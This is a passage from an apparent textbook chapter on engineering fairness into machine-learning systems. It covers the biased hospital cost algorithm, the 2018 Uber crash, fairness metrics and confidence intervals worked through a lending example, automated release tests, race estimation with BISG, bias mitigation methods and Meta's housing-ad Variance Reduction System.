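The best-documented case of a bad requirement comes from American hospitals. Many use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used algorithm's scores and the health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

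The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicted what each patient would cost in the coming year. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A team that tested only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have found little wrong.

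But cost was a poor stand-in for need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because of barriers to care, mistrust and differences in how doctors treated them. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

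A simulation produced the study's often-repeated estimate that fixing the bias would raise the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. They used the conditions patients turned out to have, which aren't available to any model in advance.

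In a second experiment, closer to what an engineer could do, the researchers trained new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The cost model would still be better for a hospital that cared mainly about spending, since the patients it picked accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the other model.

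The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the data covered nearly 3.7 million patients, and that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers judged each new model by how far it reduced this excess, according to NIHCM, a US health-care research foundation. Predicting a combination of health and cost cut the excess by 84% according to HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works. These results come from recalculating scores on stored records, so they do not show how many more patients received care.

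Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%. An STPA diagram that included the doctors would have prompted engineers to ask what the doctors could see besides the score, and whether it was enough to make them disagree with it.

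FMEA might have missed the problem, because if the team had written "predict next year's cost" as the function, the software performed it well. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry and made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Somebody had to question the target itself. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* now includes a check at the design stage of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Comparing targets can need little data. In a 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, researchers compared three possible targets on a sample of 1,024 patient records and reported that this was enough to identify the least biased one. However, the answer in their case was already known, and a team still has to think of a better target before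 it can test it.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did.

The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the investigators found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to work out that she was moving across the road. It treated her as either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

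The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could have avoided her only by braking harder than its design allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause the software neither braked nor alerted the person in the driver's seat. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

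Uber was relying on the operator to step in. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the six seconds before the crash, and for about a third of the time the car was moving on that trip. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. The company had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked recordings of the one who remained. Its system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming perfect sensors, and found that this braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

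Hazards are easier to identify after a death, but a team analyzing "predict where a pedestrian will walk" could have thought of this one without much imagination, since people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. The one-second pause is a subtler problem. It addressed a real hazard, needless hard braking, but left a human to handle another hazard without warning. In STPA terms, braking came too late and the backup controller, the human, lacked feedback. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times without exposing the weakness.

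After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even if braking could not prevent a collision. Uber also put a second operator back in the car. A requirement to slow down for a person crossing anywhere on the route, tested at night with someone pushing a bicycle, could have led to some of these changes earlier.

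### Impact assessments and what practitioners think of the methods

Before asking how a system could fail, a team can ask whether it should exist. In an impact assessment, the team answers written questions about who the product will affect, what could happen to them and what the alternatives are. The lender might conclude that no model can make a loan at 90% interest safe for people already in debt. FMEA and STPA are not designed to reach that kind of conclusion. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people's gender. Either method might make the software slightly safer, but would not determine whether anyone should automate the task.

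Their interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies in the summer of 2022 give some idea of what companies do before building. Practitioners usually began by listing possible harms, reading about similar technologies and imagining best and worst cases. Some used formal human rights or impact assessments. Participants from four of the companies described formal ethics reviews, but teams may be able to skip voluntary reviews, and reviewers sometimes had no power to act on what they found. Product teams, whose managers judged them on launches, could see the work as a delay.

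The researchers then spent about five minutes each introducing FMEA, using the example of a car tyre, and STPA, using a new surgical technique, and asked how the methods might apply to machine learning. Participants liked the structure, but several thought FMEA didn't adequately cover how people use a system. One pointed out that a large model's functions are hard to list separately because they have no clear boundaries. Participants were also bothered by likelihood scores, and one said that for some social harms you don't know whether the chance is 10% or 90%. STPA seemed better at including people and institutions, but it was less familiar, and some wanted evidence that it worked before they tried it. A product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

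These are first impressions, and only two of the 30 participants were engineers. An earlier study of eight participants by Martelaro and colleagues was more pessimistic, concluding that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems. Neither study had teams use the methods on a real product and count what they found, so the case for the methods rests largely on their record in other industries. Rismani and colleagues note that regulation and changes in how companies were organised accompanied the methods in those industries, which makes it hard to say how much the methods achieved on their own.

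### Harms that nobody in the room imagines

A hazard table contains only the hazards somebody thought of. Rismani's participants worried about "unknown unknowns" and about who was in the room, and one ethicist said that her team applied an American perspective to products used around the world. For example, a loan applicant who is leaving a violent partner may still share an email account with him. A prompt, polite message from the lender about her loan would let him know that she is raising money, even though every part of the system had worked. A room full of engineers could easily miss this danger, but someone who works at a women's shelter would probably notice it. Finding such people and explaining the product to them takes time, so teams often go without them.

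Both methods are harder still to apply to general-purpose models, because they require the team to know what the system is for. A company that sells a language model to thousands of customers cannot list everything they will do with it, and the severity of a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong number that is only a nuisance in a pub quiz could be fatal in a drug dose. Several of Rismani's participants doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined application.

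The lender can analyse hazards more easily than its supplier because it can restrict the assistant to questions about applications and fees. Applicants will still ask about divorce, tax or which debt to pay first, so the team has to decide in advance whether the assistant should answer, refuse or pass them to a person. The team also has to reopen the analysis whenever the product changes. For example, an assistant that could only read applications last month may now be able to withdraw them, which the earlier analysis won't cover.

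## Measuring bias as part of software testing

Software teams keep automated tests and rerun them whenever someone changes the code. The lender's two-point limit on the difference in wrongful refusals can become one of these tests. The team needs a formula for calculating the difference and some idea of how far to trust the result.

### The formulas

Suppose the lender runs its repayment model on 1,500 past applicants from two groups, A and B. They all applied during a trial in which the lender approved everyone, so it knows who repaid and can compare that with the model's decisions.

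| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model approves (true positive, TP) | 480 | 140 |
| Would repay, model refuses (false negative, FN) | 120 | 60 |
| Would default, model approves (false positive, FP) | 80 | 30 |
| Would default, model refuses (true negative, TN) | 320 | 270 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 500 |

Most fairness metrics compare fractions made from these counts:

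| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 56% | 34% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 10% |
| Repayment rate among the approved | TP / (TP + FP) | 86% | 82% |

The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 0.34 / 0.56 = 0.61. The ratio is 1 when the rates are equal, a condition researchers call demographic parity.

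A common benchmark for this ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from hiring guidelines published by the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's 0.61 is well below that. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The guidelines apply to employment rather than lending, though engineers have borrowed the threshold for other uses. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action expected in November 2026.

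The ratio can also mislead when nearly everyone succeeds. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the impact ratio of 0.94 looks acceptable, but the lender refuses the second group four times as often.

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same in both groups:

TP_A / (TP_A + FN_A) = TP_B / (TP_B + FN_B)

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. This is equivalent to the lender's requirement of equal wrongful refusal rates, because the wrongful refusal rate is one minus the true positive rate. The model wrongly refuses 20% of reliable applicants in group A and 30% in group B. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but the model approves 20% of group A's future defaulters and 10% of group B's, so it is stricter with group B in both respects. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim,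 2025) lists both metrics among the most commonly used, along with calibration.

Calibration is a property of the model's probabilities before the lender applies a cut-off. A model is calibrated for a group if, for every value of *s*, a share *s* of the members given a repayment probability of *s* do repay. If 85% of group B's applicants with a score of 0.80 repay, their score is too low. With the cut-off at the break-even point of 0.83, the lender rejects these applicants even though lending to them would be profitable on average.

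### Why the metrics conflict

No realistic model can satisfy all of these metrics at once, because 60% of group A would repay a loan but only 40% of group B would. Statisticians call these shares base rates.

Suppose the team gives group B the same true and false positive rates as group A. The model now approves 160 of group B's 200 reliable applicants and 60 of the other 300. Equalized odds holds exactly. But group B's selection rate is 44%, which makes the impact ratio 0.79, just short of four-fifths. Of the people it approves in group B, only 73% repay, compared with 86% in group A. The formula for that share shows why. With *p* as the base rate,

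repayment rate among the approved = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If those rates are the same in two groups and *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless the model approves no defaulters at all (or nobody who would repay).

Demographic parity has the same drawback here as in the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women. Approving 56% of group B means making 280 loans, but only 200 people in the group would repay.

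Some measures can be equal across groups at the same time. With a better model, the lender could approve 160 reliable applicants and about 27 others in group B, which would match group A on both the true positive rate and the repayment rate among the approved. The false positive rates would then differ, at 9% and 20%.

An engineer who must pick one metric should start from the harm that the requirement is meant to limit. If the main concern is wrongful refusal, equal opportunity measures it directly. Equalized odds is not necessarily safer, even though it may sound stricter. In the example above, it gave loans to 20 more reliable people in group B, but also to 30 more people who could not repay them. The lender's loss on group B would grow from $10,000 to $140,000, given that it earns $1,000 per repaid loan and loses $5,000 per default. The team could satisfy equalized odds without the extra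 defaults by lowering group A's false positive rate instead.

A sensible arrangement is to release the model only if it passes the equal opportunity test, and to watch the impact ratio, which needs no repayment records, for early signs of trouble. The head of lending should approve this arrangement before anyone sees the results.

### How far to trust a measured gap

The ten-point gap in true positive rates comes from 800 reliable applicants, and another 800 would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample, is

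√(0.80 × 0.20 / 600 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.036

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, giving 0.10 ± 0.07, or about 0.03 to 0.17. Sampling noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. About four-fifths of the variance comes from group B, so adding people from group A would narrow the interval only slightly.

Now suppose group B were a tenth of the size, and the model approved 14 of its 20 reliable applicants. The gap is still ten points, but the interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.30. The model may be treating group B just as badly, but the test can't show it. Group B would need about 90 reliable applicants for the test to distinguish a ten-point gap from chance. Groups this small are common when a team combines attributes, for example to check how the model treats immigrant women over 60.

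*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of ways to correct early warning systems after training, had 42 people of unknown gender in its test set, and one measure for that group was 0.667 with an interval from 0.44 to 0.88. The researchers used the bootstrap, which redraws the test cases at random thousands of times to show how much the metric varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for the smallest groups. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) found that common metrics also jump as the sample grows. With 20 reliable applicants, one changed decision moves the true positive rate by five percentage points.

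Noise can also make a fair model look unfair. If the lender's model truly approved 80% of reliable applicants in both groups, a test set with 600 reliable applicants from one group and 200 from the other would still show a gap of more than two points in either direction about half the time. If the team ignores the gap's direction, the measured gap will be too large on average, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) calculates that for groups of 500 and 2,000 people with identical true rates of 50%, the average measured gap is two points.

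### From a formula to a failed build

To automate the check, an engineer stores a fixed set of test cases, with each person's group and outcome, and keeps those cases out of training. The engineer writes a short program that runs the model on them, computes the gap and its interval, and compares both with the limit. Most teams already have a continuous integration service, which rebuilds the product and runs all its tests whenever someone submits a change. If the fairness test fails, the service marks the build as failed and blocks the release.

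Because of the noise, the program needs three possible results. If the whole interval lies above two points, the build fails. The lender's model fails because its interval runs from 2.9 to 17.1 points. If the whole interval lies within two points of zero, the build passes. Otherwise, the result is undecided. Showing that a gap is below two points takes about 3,100 reliable applicants in each group, even if the measured gap is exactly zero, so the lender's present test set is too small to ever produce a clear pass. The team could pool a year of applications for a full check before each major release, and use the smaller set on every build to catch large failures.

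The team should record in the test who decides what to do after a failed or undecided result. At the lender, this is the head of lending, who could hold the release, order more data, or accept the gap and write down why. An engineer can raise the threshold from 0.02 to 0.12 in a few seconds, so that change should also need the head of lending's approval.

Acting on the raw gap alone would waste much of the team's effort. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) simulated audits in which they knew whether action was justified. A rule based only on the size of the gap raised false alarms in 37% of the cases that needed no action and missed 16% of those that did. Their own rule also uses the uncertainty in the gap and the number of people in the smaller group, and it can recommend correcting the model, collecting data, monitoring or doing nothing. It reduced false alarms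 to about 4% and missed cases to about 5%. In 38 audits of benchmark data, the simple rule recommended correction 32 times and a version of theirs eight times, mostly because theirs recommended collecting more data instead.

Fan and Wang chose the loss values used in the simulations, and nobody knows the right answer for the 38 audits. When real bias was rare, their calibrated rule became too cautious, and its decisions produced a loss 54.5% higher than the lowest achievable. A small group could also wait years while the team collects more data. When numbers are small, the EEOC's guidelines suggest considering results over a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere. A deadline would also help.

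When the team replaces a version of the model, it should run the old and new versions on the same cases. Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting each group's rates alongside the change in the gap, because a gap can shrink when the better-treated group starts to do worse. If the lender's model began refusing 30% of reliable applicants in group A, equal opportunity would hold, but nobody in group B would be better off.

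The team should also decide in advance how to compute the interval. Ceross and Zhu compared two standard bootstrap methods on the same data from 2,000 simulated audits. Switching from one to the other raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43, and 13 of those 43 were false findings that the gap had shrunk. The audits also used cases that had not influenced any decision to update the model. If a team adjusts its model until it passes the same stored test, the cases in that test are no longer independent, so the team should keep a second set for the final check.

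Engineers can also break the model on purpose to check that the test detects the fault. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with a system that routes support tickets. One altered version shifted where tickets went, another lacked the main safety rules, and the automated gate rejected both on each of two datasets. But each run used only 60 tickets, and on one dataset the shifted version's policy score fell by just 0.02, roughly one ticket. A gate that sensitive may also reject harmless changes. The lender could alter a model to refuse an extra tenth of group B's reliable applicants, then check that the test rejects it and passes an unchanged model.

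Researchers also want to automate the earlier steps. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) proposes turning written requirements into tests that run on every build, but this is still a plan.

### When the lender does not know who is in which group

All of these calculations need a column showing who belongs to group B, and the most direct way to get it is to ask applicants. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex on personal loan applications, with an exception for certain self-tests, so the lender would need legal advice first. If the lender may ask, it should make answering voluntary and keep the answers away from both the model and the loan officers.

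The timing of the question can change the test result. Suppose the lender asks after its decision, and half of group B's approved applicants reply but only a quarter of the refused ones do. The approval rate among those who reply is 51%, compared with 34% for all of group B. If group A's approval rate stays at 56%, the impact ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.91, and the model appears to pass the four-fifths rule. Asking everyone before the decision would avoid this particular distortion.

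In a matched-pair test, an engineer copies an application, changes one attribute, such as sex, and compares the model's two answers. The test needs no information about real applicants, is easy to automate, and can expose a model that uses the attribute directly. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to generated text by measuring how similar two replies are in meaning, with a threshold the tester sets.

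However, if the lender has already deleted sex from the model's inputs, changing it cannot change the answer, so the model will pass the test even if occupation still acts as a stand-in for sex. Changing occupation too would mean comparing people who differ in something that may legitimately matter. Changing sex can also create unrealistic cases, such as a man whose file shows maternity leave, and *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) warns that such cases can produce false positives. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that these tests mostly reveal individual violations and do not measure gaps between groups, so they cannot replace the lender's table.

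The remaining option is to estimate. In the United States, companies often use Bayesian improved surname geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live. For each racial or ethnic group *r*,

P(*r* | surname, area) ∝ P(*r* | surname) × P(area | *r*)

Suppose 80% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 20% are Black. The share of the country's Black population that lives in her area is five times the share of its White population that lives there. The weights are 0.8 × 1 for White and 0.2 × 5 for Black, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 1.0 / 1.8, or 56%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

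The analyst then has to turn 56% into an entry in the column. With a cut-off of 50% the applicant counts as Black, and with 60% she counts as unknown and drops out of the comparison. Raising the cut-off makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer people to compare.

The choice of cut-off can decide whether a system passes. In 2022 Meta settled a US government lawsuit over housing advertisements by agreeing to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. Meta estimates race with BISG because its users do not report it. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed the system, describes a test on about 10,000 invented users and a set of invented advertisements. The racial difference was 5% or less for 54.2% of the advertisements with a 50% cut-off, but for only 12.9% with a 60% cut-off,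 although the advertisements and users were the same. (Both figures leave out the random noise that Meta adds for privacy.) Guidehouse accepted 50% as reasonable because it matched common practice. Results on real advertisements might be less sensitive to the cut-off, but a lender that uses BISG should at least report its racial gap at several cut-offs.

BISG is also more likely to identify Black applicants in mostly Black districts than in mixed ones. If the lender's model penalises applicants from the mostly Black districts, the Black applicants whom BISG identifies will have lower approval rates than those it misses, and the estimated gap may be too large. Random labelling errors shrink the estimated gap, as in the earlier example where a 20-point gap appeared to be 12. The lender can't tell which effect is larger without knowing the true race of at least some applicants.

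### What the numbers leave out

A fairness metric relies on the labels being correct. Suppose the lender's collections staff gave late payers in group A an extra week but reported those in group B as defaulters at once. If 50 of the group B applicants the model refused would have been labelled reliable in group A, then group B had 250 reliable applicants, and the model approved 140 of them. The true positive rate was 56%, not 70%, and the gap was 24 points. A confidence interval would not reveal this because it covers only sampling error. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had the same kind of flaw.

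The table also counts only people who finished an application. If another 200 people from group B gave up because the upload page rejected their payslips, the lender approved 170 of the 700 people in group B who wanted a loan, or 24%. The EEOC's guidelines account for this problem in hiring, where a small difference in selection rates may still count as adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying.

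The count also leaves out what happens to borrowers after they repay. A borrower who sells her car to make the last payment, then loses her job because she can't drive to work, still appears in the table as a true positive.

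## Reducing bias in a system that is in use

The lender's model has failed its fairness test because it refuses 20% of the reliable applicants in group A and 30% of those in group B. The team should look for a specific cause before it tries a general method. If the model counts the off-season as lost income, calculating income over twelve months may close much of the gap. If the model predicts the wrong thing, as the hospital algorithm did, the team has to change the target.

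If the team finds no such cause or cannot remove it soon, it can use bias mitigation, which means changing the data, training or decision rule to reduce a measured gap between groups.

### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing keeps every past loan in the training data but makes some loans count for more than others. Each loan gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

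The top of the fraction is how common that combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated. The bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose the training data have the same proportions as the lender's table of 1,500 applicants, of whom 800 repay. For people in group B who repay, the weight is

(500/1,500 × 800/1,500) / (200/1,500) = 1.33

The same calculation gives the other three weights:

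| | Repays | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Group B | 1.33 | 0.78 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies its error on each loan by that loan's weight. The same error about a reliable applicant therefore counts one and a half times as much in group B as in group A. In the weighted data, 53% of each group repays, so using occupation or postcode as a clue to someone's group does less to reduce the model's error.

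The weights also distort the scores. A woman in group B whose true repayment probability is 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1. If other columns reveal her group, a model trained on the weighted data will tend to multiply those odds by 1.33/0.78 and score her at about 0.87. It will score a man in group A with the same true probability at about 0.75. With the cut-off at the break-even point of 0.83, the lender approves her, refuses him, and loses an average of $200 on each loan like hers.

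Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the records are accurate. If collections staff recorded late payers in group B as defaulters too early, the group's true repayment rate is higher than the recorded rate, and the higher scores may be closer to the truth. Correcting the labels would be better still. But the lender's table comes from a trial in which it approved everyone. If those records are right, reweighing trains the model to predict equal repayment rates for groups whose rates actually differ.

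### Adding a fairness constraint to training

Training normally searches for the settings that make the model's average error, *L*, as small as possible. A fairness constraint restricts the search to settings that also keep a chosen gap within a limit. For the lender's requirement, the problem becomes

minimise *L* subject to |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ 0.02

where TPR is again the true positive rate.

Software often handles this by adding a penalty to the error, equal to λ times the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.02, and choosing the version of the model with the lowest total. Suppose one version has an error of 0.40 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.42 and a gap of 0.03. With λ at zero, the first version has the lower total. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 0.440 and 0.425, so the algorithm chooses the second. If the gap stays too large, the algorithm raises λ and continues. It usually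 works with average scores instead of approvals. A tiny change in the model's settings rarely changes a decision, so approvals rarely indicate which way to adjust the settings.

The lender needs to know each person's group during training but not when somebody applies, which is a practical advantage. But the team must retrain the model, and a gap that disappears in the training data can return among new applicants, especially if group B is small. As with the release test, the model can also meet the limit by refusing more of the reliable people in group A.

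### Setting a different cut-off for each group

Changing the cut-off is the fastest option because the model stays the same. Suppose the lender lowers group B's cut-off until it approves 160 of the 200 people who would repay and 50 of the 300 who would not.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 34% | 42% |
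| Impact ratio | – | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 86% | 82% | 76% |
| Lender's profit | $80,000 | −$10,000 | −$90,000 |

Reliable applicants now have the same chance of approval in both groups. The impact ratio is still below four-fifths, and the lender would have to make at least 14 more loans in group B to reach that level.

The change gives loans to 20 more people who can repay them and 20 more who can't. The lender earns $20,000 from the first 20 and loses $100,000 on the others, which turns a total profit of $70,000 into a loss of $10,000. It could instead raise group A's cut-off until only 70% of that group's reliable applicants get loans. Turning away 60 reliable applicants would cost the lender $60,000 in profit, but its total profit would still rise if the stricter cut-off also screened out more than 12 of group A's 80 defaulters. The cheapest way to close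 the gap may therefore be to lend to fewer people in group A, which helps nobody in group B.

Separate cut-offs can also be illegal. If they differ by race or sex, two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their group, which looks like disparate treatment. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on those grounds, and wanting to help a disadvantaged group is not a general defence. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

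The lender may not know which group an applicant belongs to. If it estimated race from surnames and addresses, it would give some people an easier cut-off because of their name and neighbourhood.

Reweighing and training constraints probably carry less legal risk than separate cut-offs, because the finished model applies one cut-off to everyone. But both methods use group membership to build the model, and a reweighed model that infers the group from occupation can treat equally reliable people differently, much as separate cut-offs do. The lender should ask a lawyer before training such a model.

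### Trying ordinary engineering first

Some routine data-science techniques have much the same effect as the specialised methods. Resampling, which teams often use when one outcome is rare, means copying or dropping rows. Copying a random third of the repayers in group B and dropping a random ninth of those in group A has about the same effect as giving group B's repayers a weight of 1.33 and group A's a weight of 0.89. Feature selection means choosing which columns the model may use. The team might drop a column that adds little accuracy but hurts seasonal workers. Neither technique depends on a fairness toolkit, which its developers may stop maintaining.

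Parziale and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary practices of this kind improve fairness with fewer resources than specialised methods. The lender can run a similar comparison on its own applicants. It could train one model with twelve-month income, one on resampled data and one with a fairness constraint, then test all three on the same held-out cases. For each model, the team should record the gap and its confidence interval, the number of reliable people approved in each group, the expected profit and the days of work. With only 200 reliable applicants in group B, the test often won't distinguish between methods whose gaps differ by a point or two. In that case, the team can reasonably choose the method that is easiest to maintain.

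### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried to reduce bias in a far larger system, under a court order and with outsiders checking the results. The dispute began when ProPublica, a news organisation, showed that companies could hide housing advertisements on Facebook from African Americans and other groups. Nearly six years later, in June 2022, the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and housing advertisements.

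The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the lawsuit as the government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The government objected to Meta encouraging advertisers to pick audiences by protected attributes, running an algorithm that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and using other algorithms to decide who in the chosen audience would see an ad.

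Meta settled on the day the government filed the case. It denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but agreed to pay the maximum legal penalty of $115,054. It also stopped offering its lookalike tool for housing ads and agreed to build a new system to reduce disparities in who sees those ads.

Disparities in delivery are the hardest of these problems to remove, because they can arise even when the advertiser wants to reach everybody. Whenever someone is about to see an advertisement, Meta holds an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

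total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a landlord's advertisement for a flat has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and the best competing advertisement has a total value of 0.20. If Meta predicts a 2% chance that one user will click, the landlord's total value is 0.25 and the user sees the landlord's advertisement. If it predicts 1% for another user, the total is 0.15 and that user sees the competing advertisement. When the predictions tend to be lower for one racial group, fewer people in that group see the landlord's advertisement, even though the landlord excluded nobody.

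### How the Variance Reduction System works

While a housing advertisement is running, Meta's new Variance Reduction System (VRS) periodically compares the people who have seen it with the people who were eligible to see it. A machine-learning module then adjusts the bid up or down for each potential viewer. If it multiplied the landlord's bid by 1.6 for the second user, the total would rise to 0.21 and she would see the advertisement for the flat. The module uses the latest comparison and a numerical summary of the person to predict which adjustment is most likely to bring the audience closer to the eligible one. It does not receive the person's race or sex.

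Meta counts impressions, which are single showings of an advertisement. A group's eligible share is its share of all the advertising impressions that eligible users received on Meta in the past 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of the impressions of this one advertisement. The distance between the two audiences is

distance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

with the sum running over the groups. (Meta calls this "variance", but it is not what statisticians mean by the word.) Suppose the eligible shares are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% White and 10% other, and the delivered shares are 12%, 18%, 60% and 10%. The differences add up to 20 points, so the distance is 10%, and a tenth of the impressions would have to go to different groups for the two audiences to match. Meta knows most users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

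In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on targets. Each one sets the share of housing advertisements that must stay within a distance of 5% or 10%, and most of the targets rose after the first few months. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, published these results for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Distance | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
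|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and the results improved. But in the summer of 2024, the audience that saw the advertisement still differed in racial makeup from the eligible audience by more than 10% for about one in seven of these advertisements.

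The reviewer's independence has limits. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse applies the same formula as Meta to totals that Meta supplies, so its results match Meta's to the first decimal place in each report. It doesn't run test advertisements or receive data on costs.

Guidehouse reported some faults. In late 2023, about a tenth of the samples Meta used to estimate eligible audiences contained fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. In early 2024, Meta left some advertisements out of the calculation because the advertiser had also tagged them with another category, such as credit. Guidehouse recalculated the results with these advertisements included, and Meta still passed.

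Guidehouse also tested the random noise that Meta adds for privacy. On invented advertisements, the noise raised the average distance from 5.0% to 6.7%, which suggests that it usually makes Meta's results look worse. The effect on a single advertisement can be large. Across 30 runs on identical data, the measured distance of one invented advertisement ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.

### What the targets leave out

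Meta can meet the targets without showing housing advertisements to more people. Because the distance is calculated from impressions, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced between the sexes. Imana and colleagues, who give this example, recommend counting people instead.

Every advertisement above the minimum size also counts equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 American political advertisements with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. A target of 81% lets Meta miss the limit on 19% of its advertisements. If these were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. The calculation shows what the terms permit, but it isn't evidence that Meta has done this. It also assumes that spending on housing advertisements is about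 as uneven as spending on political ones.

VRS uses the audience the advertiser chose as its baseline and does not try to widen that audience. If a landlord advertises only around a town where 5% of users are Black, delivering 5% of impressions to Black users gives a distance of zero.

### What the independent tests found

Imana and colleagues also bought advertisements and ran each one twice, once with VRS and once without. They turned VRS on by labelling one copy as housing. The advertisements were actually for other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses, because running a housing advertisement without declaring it would have broken Meta's rules. They drew their audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for a day. They made 36 comparisons, half by race and half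 by sex.

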